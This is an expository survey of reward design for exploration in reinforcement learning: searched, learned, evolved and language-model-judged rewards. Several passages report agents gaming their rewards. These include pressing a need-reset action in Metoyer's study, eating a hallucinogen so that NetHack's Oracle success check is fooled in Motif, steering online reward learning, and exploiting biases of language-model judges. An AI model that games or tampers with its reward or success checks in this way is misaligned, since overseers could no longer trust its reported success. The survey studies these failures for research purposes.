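A designer who does not know which steps a task requires can use a program to choose the reward. The program tries many reward functions, trains an agent on each, and keeps the one whose agent does best on a separate measure of success.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set out the aim of such a search, now known as the optimal reward problem. The search has two levels. At the inner level, an agent spends a lifetime in an environment and learns from a candidate reward r. At the outer level, the designer scores the history h of that lifetime with a measure F, such as the amount of food eaten. The optimal reward r* is the candidate with the highest average score:

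r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

The average E covers a chosen set of environments as well as chance. The agent trains only on r and never receives F.

If the candidates include a reward that gives the agent F step by step, r* scores at least as well as that reward. It can score much higher when the agent has a short life, a poor memory or a limited ability to plan.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent on a 3-by-3 grid whose three rows are dead-end corridors. One worm is at the far end of a corridor, and the agent can't see it until they are on the same tile. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The measure F is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The agent plans with a model of the world that it learns from experience, but the model uses only the agent's current observation,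 so it doesn't record which ends the agent has already checked.

The obvious reward is 1 for each worm eaten. Agents with this reward ate about one worm in a lifetime. The model predicts food where the agent has found it before, but no worm can appear there until the agent has eaten one somewhere else, so the agent gets stuck.

The researchers then searched over rewards of the form

r = β_F × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c),

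where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state.

| Reward | β_F | β_c | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Worms only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The best reward gives the agent 0.49 for an action it last took two steps ago and 0.89 for one it last took ten steps ago. Eating a worm adds only 0.147, about a sixth of the reward for the action last taken ten steps ago, even though the designer cares only about worms.

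This exploration also lasts, because c grows again whenever the agent stops taking an action, making every corridor worth checking again. A bonus based on visit counts fades permanently, since the counts can only rise. Singh and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping could not have produced lasting exploration, because it would have left the agent with the same best policy, which gets stuck.

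A reward found by search can also encourage exploration long before that exploration is useful. In another experiment, two boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps and contained food after that. The agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards gave a hungry agent −0.01 on steps when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore learned to find and open boxes while they were still empty, and began eating regularly as soon as food appeared. Agents with some other rewards kept both boxes open even more often but did not take the time to eat.

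### A reward fitted to one learner

The best reward in the worm example makes up for the agent's inability to remember which ends it has checked. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) gave the same task to an agent that could remember. With no exploration reward, that agent ate about 115 worms per 1,000 steps in runs of 200,000 steps, compared with 75 for the forgetful agent with the best reward and 6 for a random agent.

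Sorg and colleagues also tested agents that could always see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. A reward found by search made no difference to agents that planned eight or more steps ahead, which was far enough to reach the worm from anywhere. It also made no difference to agents that did not plan at all, since they acted at random under any reward. It helped agents between these extremes a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further. They conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a separate inner reward. This fits the Bayes-adaptive view, in which an ideal learner explores only for the sake of the task.

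A reward chosen to suit one learner may not suit another. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this in a world from the 2009 paper, where an agent has to drink before it can eat and is scored by the number of steps on which it is not hungry. They ranked thousands of reward functions by how well agents did with them. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, the new rankings were largely uncorrelated with the old. They also asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for this task. In 68 per cent of cases, the reward was overfitted to the expert's other choices. A designer who upgrades the agent may therefore have to repeat the search.

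### From exhaustive search to gradients

Trying every candidate is practical only for small sets of rewards. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, reviews several alternatives. In 2010, Niekum, Barto and Spector used genetic programming, which treats rewards as small programs, combines and mutates the best ones, and tests the results. They expected reward search to help most when environments vary or change and when agents have short lives.

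Other researchers improve a single reward gradually by following a gradient. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, did this during the agent's own life. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, later learned an inner reward by gradient for agents that adjust their policies directly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, set out the calculation. Let θ be the parameters of the policy and φ those of the inner reward. The agent first takes a training step of size α on its inner return:

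θ′ = θ + α × ∂J_in/∂θ

The chain rule then shows how a change in the reward would have altered the task return, by way of the policy:

∂J_task/∂φ = ∂J_task/∂θ′ × ∂θ′/∂φ

Suppose φ is the reward for opening a drawer, and a higher θ makes the robot open drawers more often. If α is 0.1 and the slope of the inner return is 2φ, one gradient step gives θ′ = θ + 0.2φ. If the task return rises by 0.5 for each unit of θ, it rises by 0.1 for each unit of φ, so φ should go up.

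The method can fail if the robot in the example has never found the coin. All its experience then has a task return of zero, so the estimated slope of the task return is also zero and φ does not change. The learned reward is meant to help when task rewards are sparse, but it can't start to improve until the agent has earned some task reward. The calculation also covers only the next training step, while the benefit of exploring may come much later.

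Wang and colleagues use a simpler rule, which adjusts φ until the inner reward and the task reward push the policy in similar directions. Their agents learned faster than those trained with rival methods in five test domains. The researchers still had to list the events the reward could draw on, such as picking up a weapon or touching poison. According to the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), potential-based shaping has a theorem that it preserves the task's best policy, but rewards learned by this kind of two-level optimization do not.

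#### Learning over many lifetimes

One way to credit a reward for slow benefits is to judge it over whole lifetimes, each containing many episodes. Exploring in an early episode can then count in the reward's favour if it improves later ones. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues learned rewards over many lifetimes. According to Metoyer's summary, these rewards also worked for other kinds of agents and when the environment's dynamics changed, so a learned reward doesn't have to overfit to one learner.

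In the same year, Alet and colleagues searched for curiosity algorithms written as programs. Metoyer reports that two of the programs they found matched or beat published curiosity algorithms in very different domains. A designer can read a program to see what it rewards, which is much harder with a neural network.

Later work often searches for more than the reward. In 2025, Oh and colleagues used a population of agents in many environments to discover a complete learning rule. It beat existing rules on Atari games and did better than several algorithms on benchmarks not used in the search. Other researchers use language models to write candidate rewards as code.

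Two papers from early 2026 leave the exploration rewards as they are but change how the agent uses them. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automatically adjusts β, the weight of the exploration bonus, during training because the best weight can vary between tasks, stages of training and states. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) trains a separate exploratory policy on each of several exploration rewards. It then computes how each policy would have to change to earn more task reward and passes that information back to a base policy, whose own objective includes only the task reward.

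### Rewards that change between generations

In all these methods, someone chooses the outer measure. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tried to do without one. In the paper's simulated world, plants grow and creatures called Ents eat, reproduce and die. An Ent lives for at most about 200 simulated seconds. All the Ents share one policy, which PPO keeps training as they live. Nobody resets the world if the population dies out.

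An Ent's reward is a weighted sum of seven components. At the start, the weights are 0.3 for food, 1 for an offspring and 0.3 for picking up a coin. There is also a penalty for pain and early death, and smaller rewards for three other things that Ents can exchange. Every weight except the one for pain can change, by a rule called RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation):

1. Each Ent inherits from its mother a weight for each component and a record of how much reward that component should have brought by each age.
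2. During its life, the Ent adds up the reward it actually receives from each component.
3. When it gives birth, it compares the totals with the record for its age. If a component has brought more than expected, the weight and the expectation both rise by a small fixed amount. If it has brought less, both fall.
4. The offspring inherits the new values.

Suppose a mother has earned a total reward of 6 from coins by an age for which the recorded total is 4. Her offspring then receive slightly more reward for each coin than she did, whether or not coins are useful. The rule works only if mothers who waste time on coins have fewer offspring, so that most of the weights in the next generation come from mothers who collected less than expected.

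Coins are useless in this world, and collecting them takes time away from eating and reproducing. With a fixed policy, populations survived up to 30 coins every ten seconds and always died out at 50 or more. Bailey then raised the supply steadily from 10, either to 107 coins after 10,000 seconds (slow) or to 150 (fast). In other tests, picking up a coin increased an Ent's energy and its chance of reproducing (a "vitamin") or reduced both (a "poison").

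| Test | Populations that survived | Final weight on coins |
|---|---|---|
| Useless coins, slow, learning with fixed rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.3 (fixed) |
| Useless coins, slow, with RULE | 8 of 10 | 0.03 |
| Useless coins, fast, learning with fixed rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.3 (fixed) |
| Useless coins, fast, with RULE | 10 of 12 | 0.04 |
| Useless coins, fast, with RULE and evolving bodies | 0 of 12 | – |
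| Vitamins, fast, with RULE | 12 of 12 | 1.0 (the maximum) |
| Weak poison, slow, with RULE | 9 of 12 | 0.01 |
| Strong poison, fast, with RULE | 0 of 12 | – |

Learning alone did not save any population, because the Ents kept getting better at earning a reward that was killing them. With RULE, most populations reduced the weight on coins in time. Bailey attributes the collapse under strong poison to how fast the supply rose, but that test also used a stronger poison, so either could be the cause. When the Ents' bodies could also evolve, populations coped with the slow rise in 9 of 12 runs but never with the fast one.

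Bailey stopped every run at 20,000 seconds, or about 100 maximum lifespans. Well into the runs, some lineages still developed higher weights on coins and died out when the extra coins brought no benefit. This variation allows a population to respond if coins later become useful, but the experiments don't show whether the variation would continue indefinitely.

In a further test, Bailey trained a population that had never encountered coins, gave the coin component a weight of 0.001, and then introduced either useless coins or vitamins. The weight stayed near zero for useless coins and reached its maximum for vitamins after about 15,000 seconds. However, the reward function already included the coin component. RULE cannot add a component for something the designer did not foresee, and Bailey leaves that problem open.

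Agents that influence their own future rewards may also be able to game them. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, show that an agent that learns its reward function while maximizing it may deliberately steer the learning, or refuse to learn. In Bailey's world, behaviour that brings more reward than expected also raises future rewards for the same behaviour, so the weights could in principle keep rising. Bailey looked for this in a stable environment and found no systematic rise, possibly because the need to survive limits how much time an Ent can spend on any one activity. Bailey warns that agents in a more complex world might find other ways to exploit the rule.

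### A search over four drives

Metoyer's new study searched for an exploration reward in MiniGrid, then tested it on a task and a loophole not used in the search. Each candidate reward had four needs, relieved by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and toggling a door or box. The reward has the same form as the earlier capped reward, but each need h_k has three adjustable settings: its weight w_k, how much one event relieves it, and how fast it grows back. At each step, the agent's reward is the decrease in Σ w_k × h_k², so a negative weight penalizes the event that relieves that need.

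Half of the 240 candidates were random, and half came from CMA-ES, a method that concentrates its search around its best earlier candidates. Metoyer trained agents with each candidate three times on DoorKey and three times on UnlockPickup, where the agent has to unlock a door and pick up an object. Retesting the three best candidates from each method brought the total to 1,560 training runs. A candidate's score was its agents' average success rate over all of training, so it reflected how fast they learned as well as their final success.

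In the winning CMA-ES reward, all the weights are positive, and only the need for new views grows back. The others disappear after one event. Needs again start at 0.5, so the first pick-up of an episode earns

0.632 × 0.5² = 0.16,

the first drop earns 0.24 and the first toggle 0.10. After that, these events earn nothing until the next episode, so an agent cannot profit from repeatedly dropping and picking up a key.

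KeyCorridor was the real test because neither search had used it. Before the search began, Metoyer publicly registered three comparisons for it: the task reward alone, a bonus for views that are new in the current episode, and the best random candidate. The table also includes the earlier capped reward. Each cell gives the average success rate over training, then the number of runs out of 20 that solved the task.

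| Reward | KeyCorridor (unseen) | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.004, 0 | 0.286, 8 | 0.003, 0 |
| New-view bonus | 0.064, 0 | 0.603, 17 | 0.006, 0 |
| Best random candidate | 0.298, 0 | 0.867, 20 | 0.294, 3 |
| Best CMA-ES candidate | 0.457, 4 | 0.837, 20 | 0.349, 8 |
| Earlier capped reward | 0.768, 20 | 0.903, 20 | 0.073, 1 |

The CMA-ES reward won all three registered comparisons on the unseen task, KeyCorridor, but solved it in only 4 of 20 runs. The earlier capped reward solved it in all 20, but Metoyer had set that reward by hand to count only picking up a key and opening the locked door. On UnlockPickup, where the capped reward counted any pick-up and any door, it did much worse than the CMA-ES reward. Knowing which events matter apparently helped more than the search did, although the two rewards also differ in whether the need to open doors grows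 back.

Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that the growing need is part of the explanation. KeyCorridor has several closed doors, so an agent with the searched reward may use up its toggling reward on the first door it opens, while the capped reward keeps attracting the agent to the locked one. Both training tasks involve a key and a door in a short sequence, so they gave no advantage in the search to a reward that could cope with several doors.

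CMA-ES, the more sophisticated search method, had no clear advantage over random search. When Metoyer retested the finalists, all three from CMA-ES scored lower and all three from random search scored higher. In the final tests, the two winners did not differ reliably on the training tasks. A few yes-or-no choices may matter most, such as whether to reward pick-ups and toggles and whether those needs grow back. If there are four such choices, about 1 in 16 random candidates would get them all right, or 7 or 8 of the 120.

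#### The reset action

Metoyer then used the winning CMA-ES reward to retrain agents on DoorKey, with and without an action that set all four needs to zero. Adding this action reduced the average success rate over training from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 scored by agents trained on the task reward alone. The number of solved runs fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20.

The agents' total from the searched reward rose slightly, from 0.592 to 0.637 per episode, almost the maximum of 0.640. As in the earlier experiments, their behaviour stayed close to random, and late in training they pressed the reset on only 7.9 per cent of steps. Metoyer had predicted the collapse before running the test, because pressing the reset would always earn reward when all the weights are positive. The search could not have prevented it, because no candidate had trained in a world with a reset action.

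### Specifying the outer measure

A designer who uses a search must still specify what they want, but in the outer measure rather than the reward, and any gap in that measure affects which reward wins. If the measure for the boat in CoastRunners were the game's points, the search would favour whichever reward got the boat circling in the lagoon soonest. The reset experiment shows that even a good measure is not enough. Success at DoorKey was exactly what Metoyer wanted, but the training environments left out a loophole that the agent later encountered. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the search, along with tasks that differ in structure, though this helps only with exploits somebody has thought of.

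The case for searching anyway is that outcomes are easier to judge than exploration. In the worm example, the researchers only had to count worms, not decide how much a neglected corridor was worth compared with a meal. Few people would have guessed a ratio of six to one. Booth and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Their 30 experts had a simple and correct measure, the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. Yet even in a small grid world, 53 per cent of them wrote a reward whose best policy departed significantly from the task. For these experts, stating the outcome would have been safer than writing the reward.

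This argument works best when the designer wants exploration in order to find a task reward. A designer who wants the robot to survey its room could also judge the outcome by asking the robot afterwards which lamp each switch controls. The search would favour rewards that make the robot learn what the questions cover, so the designer would need questions broad enough to represent everything worth knowing.

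Judging outcomes helps least when the designer wants new things without end, because there is no final outcome to score. Whoever runs the search must then define progress. In *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, Meier and Mujika (2022) repeatedly retrain a neural network to reward more complex behaviour, and their simulated robots learned front flips and running on one leg. Their outer measure is complexity, which is about as hard to define as exploration. Bailey relies on survival instead, which favours exploring only when it helps the population to live. When useless coins first appeared in their world, the Ents learned to avoid the area where the coins fell. This was good for the population, but a designer who wanted curious agents would have hoped for the opposite.

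## Rewards from a language model's judgement of what is interesting

Suppose the robot builds a red tower, then the same tower with one blue brick, then with two. Each tower is new and takes a little practice, so the robot keeps getting rewarded for rarity or for improving its skills, although most people would lose interest by the third. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) describe an agent that could endlessly rearrange silverware in the same way. They argue that hand-written formulas for what is interesting keep failing like this, and propose using a language model to judge instead. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their text may have learned a distinction that nobody has managed to put into a formula.

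Such a model may also help with what *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) describes as a chicken-and-egg problem. An agent cannot tell that something leads to interesting results until it has tried it. In DoorKey, an agent has to discover by accident that the key matters, while a language model has been trained on text about keys and doors.

### Motif's reward for game messages

The first large test of this idea as a reward for exploring used NetHack, a video game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different in every game. Between 10 and 20 per cent of its screens show a short message, such as "The door opens." Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, turned these messages into a reward in three steps:

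1. **Comparing messages.** They recorded about 10 million observations from other agents' games and drew 500,000 pairs. For each pair, the language model Llama 2 wrote down what it knew about NetHack, analysed the two messages and chose the better one, or neither.
2. **Fitting a reward model.** A smaller neural network gives each message m a score r(m). Training adjusts the scores until the formula below matches Llama 2's choices as closely as possible.
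3. **Training the agent.** PPO trains an agent on these scores, either alone or added to a task reward.

The formula in the second step is

P(m₁ beats m₂) = e^r(m₁) ÷ (e^r(m₁) + e^r(m₂)),

so a message that scores one point higher than another should win 73 per cent of their comparisons. In the third step, the agent's reward for a message is r(m) ÷ N(m)^k, where N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode and k sets how quickly the reward fades. Messages that score below a threshold earn nothing.

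Agents trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. Two other tasks gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents with the task reward alone never succeeded, and neither did agents that also had the RND bonus, but Motif's reward got agents there even without the task reward. (On the easiest task, reaching the second level, RND ended up ahead.)

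Many of the highest-scoring messages described exploration, such as opening a door, finding a hidden passage or pushing aside a boulder. The agents also fought more monsters and lived longer than agents trained on the game's score, which hurried down to levels where they were too weak to survive.

Motif had some help with the score, because its standard prompt told Llama 2 to prefer progress towards a high score, for instance by killing monsters or collecting gold, and the recorded games came from agents that had trained on the score. Agents still did well without such hints in the prompt, though not as well. Changing the prompt also changed what the agents pursued. They collected 106 per cent more gold when the prompt favoured gold, and made 150 per cent more kills when it favoured combat. The reward therefore reflects the designer's instructions as well as any judgement by the language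 model of what is interesting.

Llama 2 favours an open door, which is not a discovery in itself, because of what may lie beyond it. The agent therefore gets its reward early and learns faster. But this also rewards a means as if it were an end, a mistake that Marklund and colleagues warn about. Dividing the reward by N(m)^k limits this problem within an episode.

### The hallucinated Oracle

The hardest task gave a reward of 50 for standing next to the Oracle, a character found more than five levels down. Agents trained on only the task reward or only Motif's reward never managed it. Agents trained on the sum of the two succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. Nobody had previously reported real progress on this task without human demonstrations.

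When Klissarov and colleagues watched these agents, they found that they almost never left the first level. The agents had learned a different route to the reward:

1. Survive for thousands of steps until a yellow mold appears, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. Kill it and eat the corpse. The game then displays monsters as randomly chosen characters.
3. Stay close to another monster without attacking it, even if it attacks.
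4. Wait until the game displays that monster as the Oracle. The program that checks for success goes by appearances, so it declares the task complete.

This is reward tampering, because the agent altered what the success check received. Klissarov and colleagues call the wider phenomenon misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that each lead to sensible behaviour lead to bad behaviour when added together. The loophole was in the task reward from the start, but agents trained on that reward alone were too unskilled to reach it. Adding Motif's reward taught agents to fight and survive long enough to find the loophole. Testing each reward separately would therefore not have revealed the problem.

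The result also depended on the prompt's wording. Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second prompt with nearly the same meaning. They replaced "descriptions" with "messages" and asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty. Agents trained with the resulting reward went down through the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. On the score task, the choice of prompt made no significant difference, so a designer who tested only on that task would not have noticed that the wording mattered.

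The loophole is easy to close once someone notices it. In a version of the task that did not count success during hallucination, Motif still performed well, though with a lower success rate.

### Choosing tasks worth practising

Zhang and colleagues use a language model to choose which tasks the agent practises, without changing the reward for each task. Their method, OMNI, first measures learning progress on every task as the gap between the agent's recent success rate and a slower-moving average. A gap in either direction counts, so the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting. Given the tasks the agent already does well, the language model then predicts which others people would find interesting. If it predicts that a task is boring, OMNI multiplies the chance of practising that task by 0.001.

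One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The test had 15 interesting tasks, such as making a pickaxe; 90 boring ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood; and 1,023 at which the agent always failed. If the agent were improving equally at all the interesting and boring tasks, choosing tasks by learning progress alone would give the interesting ones 14 per cent of the practice. Adding the language model's judgements would raise their share to 99 per cent.

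The other tests used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 possible instructions, and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. In the kitchen, GPT-4 proposed new tasks throughout training and wrote the conditions for completing them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned when the agent's success rate reaches 20 per cent in the first two worlds or 60 per cent in the kitchen.

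| How the agent's tasks are chosen | Crafter | BabyAI | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| By learning progress and the language model | 82 | 8 | 13 |

In Crafter, the agents learned 3, 9 and 14 of the 15 interesting tasks under the three methods. But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring, and most of the boring tasks were repeats of an interesting one. The test therefore shows that a language model can recognize repetition, which is only a small part of judging what is interesting. In the kitchen, the other two methods drew on randomly generated tasks that were often too hard, so OMNI may owe much of its lead to having tasks of a suitable difficulty.

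*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) has language models write the simulated worlds as well. The system keeps an archive of every task its agents have solved or failed. A language model reads a group of similar tasks from the archive, proposes a new one, and writes code for its world, its reward and a check for success. A second judge then compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it is uninteresting. Otherwise, an agent trains on the task and the result goes into the archive.

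In one run with a simulated wheeled robot, agents solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second judge rejected 1. After an agent failed on a course full of obstacles, the system proposed one with fewer. Removing either the archive or the judgement of interest made the tasks less varied.

The evidence that this process would continue indefinitely is weaker. Faldor and colleagues trained no agents in the 200-task runs that illustrate its variety, because they assumed that every task was solvable. In the five shorter runs with training, their measure of progress kept rising, but it counted only tasks that a language model judged interesting, which favours a system whose tasks have already passed such a judge. The success checks were also unreliable. In a study with 50 participants, they matched people's verdicts 72.7 per cent of the time. A task wrongly archived as solved can become the basis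 for harder ones.

### Suggesting goals and writing reward code

A language model can also propose goals for the agent to pursue. In ELLM, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model reads a description of the agent's situation and suggests what to try next. The agent's reward is the similarity between the suggested goal and a caption of what happened. In Crafter, this led agents to complete a wider range of tasks.

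The measure of similarity matters a great deal. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, built a faster version of ELLM that compares texts by their words, ignoring their order. This version nearly matched Motif on NetHack. The researchers also gave one agent the goal of collecting gold without killing monsters, and another the goal of killing monsters without collecting gold. The two agents behaved almost identically, because the goals use much the same words.

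Eureka, by Ma and colleagues (2023), has the language model write the reward function as a program. Agents train on the program, and the language model revises it after reading statistics on how they did. Zheng and colleagues point out that such a program needs readable facts about the environment, such as positions and speeds, and they doubt that it could easily handle images or free text. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a recent version for sparse-reward tasks. Automatic diagnostics check for signs of failure after a short trial run, and the language model then gets up to three attempts to repair its code. The method catches only the kinds of failure that the diagnostics cover.

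### Judging what the agent finds

Motif needs a varied set of recorded games before training can start, so some other agent has to explore first. Zheng and colleagues removed this requirement with ONI, which uses a language model to label the agent's own messages as helpful or unhelpful while the agent trains. The language model is far too slow to read every message, so it labelled about 810,000 over 2 billion steps, and a small network learned to predict its labels for the rest. ONI matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, where it scored lower. That difference is hard to interpret because Motif's agents had succeeded by hallucinating in the game.

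SENSEI, by Sancaktar and colleagues, extends Motif from messages to images. An agent first explores using a reward for disagreement among several predictors. GPT-4 then compares pairs of images from this period, and a network learns a score for interest from its choices. The agent's new reward is

interest + β × disagreement,

where β rises once the agent reaches a situation that scores highly for interest. The agent therefore heads for promising places and experiments when it gets there.

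The second term, disagreement, was essential. In one task, the agent had to fetch a key and open a chest, which ended the episode. An agent rewarded for interest alone often brought the key to the chest and then stayed beside it, because standing there kept earning a high score and opening the chest would have stopped the reward. An agent rewarded for both interest and disagreement opened the chest more often than one rewarded for disagreement alone.

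Exploring in this way also prepared agents for later tasks. In a second task involving a key and a locked room, PPO needed more than 20 million steps to succeed consistently. Sancaktar and colleagues report a roughly hundredfold advantage from starting with SENSEI's model of the world, although that agent had already explored for 500,000 steps. On a simulated desk, SENSEI's robot arm handled most objects more often than arms trained with RND or disagreement alone, but each method had only three runs.

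In the more recent *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes concepts and actions that an agent could use in its plans, and the agent tests them in the environment. The agent keeps a proposal only if the proposal lets it reach enough previously unreachable goals to justify the extra complexity. The resulting collections were smaller and carried over better to new tasks than those of rival methods, in comparisons that included Motif. The test guards against proposals that merely sound good, but somebody still has to choose the goals.

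### A fixed taste

Motif's reward model is frozen, so it gives "The door opens." the same score in an agent's first game and its millionth. Because the message counts restart with each episode, the agent can keep earning this reward, but the reward never shifts towards anything new. Open-endedness requires novelty relative to an observer, and a door opening soon stops being novel to an observer that learns.

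ONI only partly solves this. The reward model learns from new messages, but the language model that labels them stays the same, so new events are still judged by the old standard. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest repeating the comparisons on images from SENSEI's own exploration, so that each round starts from more complex behaviour. They also found that the first round partly reinforced the initial explorer's tendencies, which further rounds could strengthen. Zhang and colleagues propose updating the judge with human evaluations as often as necessary.

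*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) uses a program to judge what is interesting, and searches for the program that leads to the most long-term external reward. As with other searches for a reward, the designer then has to specify the external reward.

OMNI-EPIC's second judge could reject a task that it would have accepted before a similar one entered the archive, so what counts as new can change even if the judge doesn't. But showing a judge earlier work can also mislead it. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), judges sometimes correctly judged a research idea to be old without being given any related papers. When they were given five, they compared the idea with each one, found that none covered it completely and classified it as new. OMNI-EPIC's judge could make the same mistake because it, too, is given only the nearest entries in its archive.

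### Errors that training can find

Llama 2 tended to choose longer messages, regardless of content. This did limited harm in NetHack because the game generates the messages. An agent that writes its own ideas can make them longer, and training will encourage this if longer ideas earn more reward. Zhang and colleagues expect any judge to develop similar faults once a system optimizes for its approval.

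*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* tested language models as judges of research ideas, using a fixed set of original ideas by people mixed with unoriginal ones. The judges did worse when language models, rather than people, had written the unoriginal ideas, and some did worse than chance. This weakness matters if a judge supplies the reward, because the system in training would be producing the kind of text that the judge misjudges.

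Judges can also score ideas too highly to work as filters. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) asked several language models to score research ideas for novelty. No model correctly gave any idea the lowest score, 1, and most of the scores were 3 or 4.

Designers try to use the judge's prompt to block known tricks. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) instructs its judge of computer programs to ignore renamed variables, new comments and layout changes. Under the same prompt, different numerical settings count as a meaningful change if they could affect performance. A program generator could therefore pass by repeatedly adjusting one number, much like the robot with its blue bricks.

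### How closely judges match people

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked 63 people to rate school competition problems in mathematics for interest and difficulty, from 0 to 100. They compared each problem's average rating with the averages from language models. The models' ratings accounted for between 48 and 78 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. Ratings from one half of the participants accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the other half's, so the best models predicted the average about as well as other people did.

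The models' ratings differed from people's in two ways that matter for a reward. Reasoning models rated interest and difficulty almost identically, with one accounting for at least 90 per cent of the variation in the other, compared with 47 per cent for the average participant. An agent rewarded by such a model could increase its reward simply by making its problems harder. Most models' ratings also failed to reflect how much people disagree. A single model's ratings would have to move by 12 to 22 points on average to match the human ratings, compared with 9.5 points for one half of the participants to match the other. Pooling several models reduced this to about 9 points, even on problems not used to choose the pool. These figures are rough because the study had only 18 problems.

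Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested how well a language model's ratings predicted which theorems mathematicians had already singled out, compared with measurable features such as the length of the statement and the depth of the proof. The theorems came from Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, whose contributors mark some theorems as the main results of a file, link some from public lists and refer to others by name. Each figure is the chance that a theorem they singled out ranks above one they did not, within the same branch of mathematics. Guessing would give 0.5.

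| Ranking theorems by | Main results | Public lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Language model, reading the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Features and language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The ratio in the first row, which some systems use as their only measure of interest, did worst. When the language model could also read the proofs, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them by 0.045 on the public lists. The main judge, Qwen2.5-32B, dates from 2024, so a newer model may do better.

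Gangloff found that one shared set of weights on the features kept 91 to 99 per cent of the predictive signal for all three kinds of choice, which suggests that there is a common human taste to learn. But these choices come from a single mathematical culture, and agreement within it may reflect what its members have learned to value together.

Gangloff attributes the language model's lead on the public lists to its knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach and survey as landmarks. That knowledge helps least with a theorem that nobody has seen before, which is what an exploring agent should be looking for. The features don't depend on this knowledge and can be computed as soon as a proof exists. But an agent can exploit them more easily, because it can lengthen a proof without making its theorem any more interesting.

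## Agents that choose their own goals and tasks

A designer can also keep the reward simple and rely on the choice of goals to make the robot explore. Suppose the robot picks a goal, such as lighting the third lamp, and earns 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. A program can easily check whether the robot reached the goal, and the reward doesn't measure novelty, surprise or interest. Whether the robot explores now depends on which goals it picks. If it always picks the third lamp, it soon succeeds every time and discovers nothing else. If it picks at random from a long list, it may spend most of its time on impossible goals.

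Researchers call agents that set their own goals "autotelic". The designer of such an agent has to write a rule for choosing goals instead of a formula for exploration, and that rule can fail in some of the same ways.

### Goals the agent is getting better at

One rule for choosing goals favours those on which the agent's success rate is changing. This applies the idea of learning progress to skills, as OMNI does before using a language model to identify which tasks are interesting.

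Progress is hard to measure when the list of goals is long. An agent that divides 500,000 episodes equally among 25,000 goals tries each one only 20 times, which is too few to follow a changing success rate. Testing the agent regularly on every goal would take far too many extra episodes. An expert could sort the goals into groups and measure progress for each group, but would have to know in advance which goals belong together.

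Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, instead trained a language model to estimate the agent's chance of success from the text of a goal. The model learns to represent similar goals in similar ways, so a result on one goal also changes the estimates for others like it. If C(g) is the estimated chance of success on goal g, then

learning progress = |C(g) now − C(g) some time ago|.

As in OMNI, a fall counts as much as a rise. The agent picks goals in proportion to this number, except for a share that it picks at random, which drops from 100 per cent at the start to 20 per cent.

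Gaven and colleagues tested the method in Little-Zoo, a world described in text, where the agent can pick up objects, grow plants and raise animals. Of its 25,000 goals, 80 per cent were impossible because the scene lacked something the agent needed. Only 25 involved raising carnivores, the hardest task. Within 500,000 episodes, the agent was succeeding at least 90 per cent of the time in every category of possible goal. No other method achieved this without an expert sorting the goals into groups. An agent given such groups learned faster because the impossible goals were all in one group, which it could easily discard.

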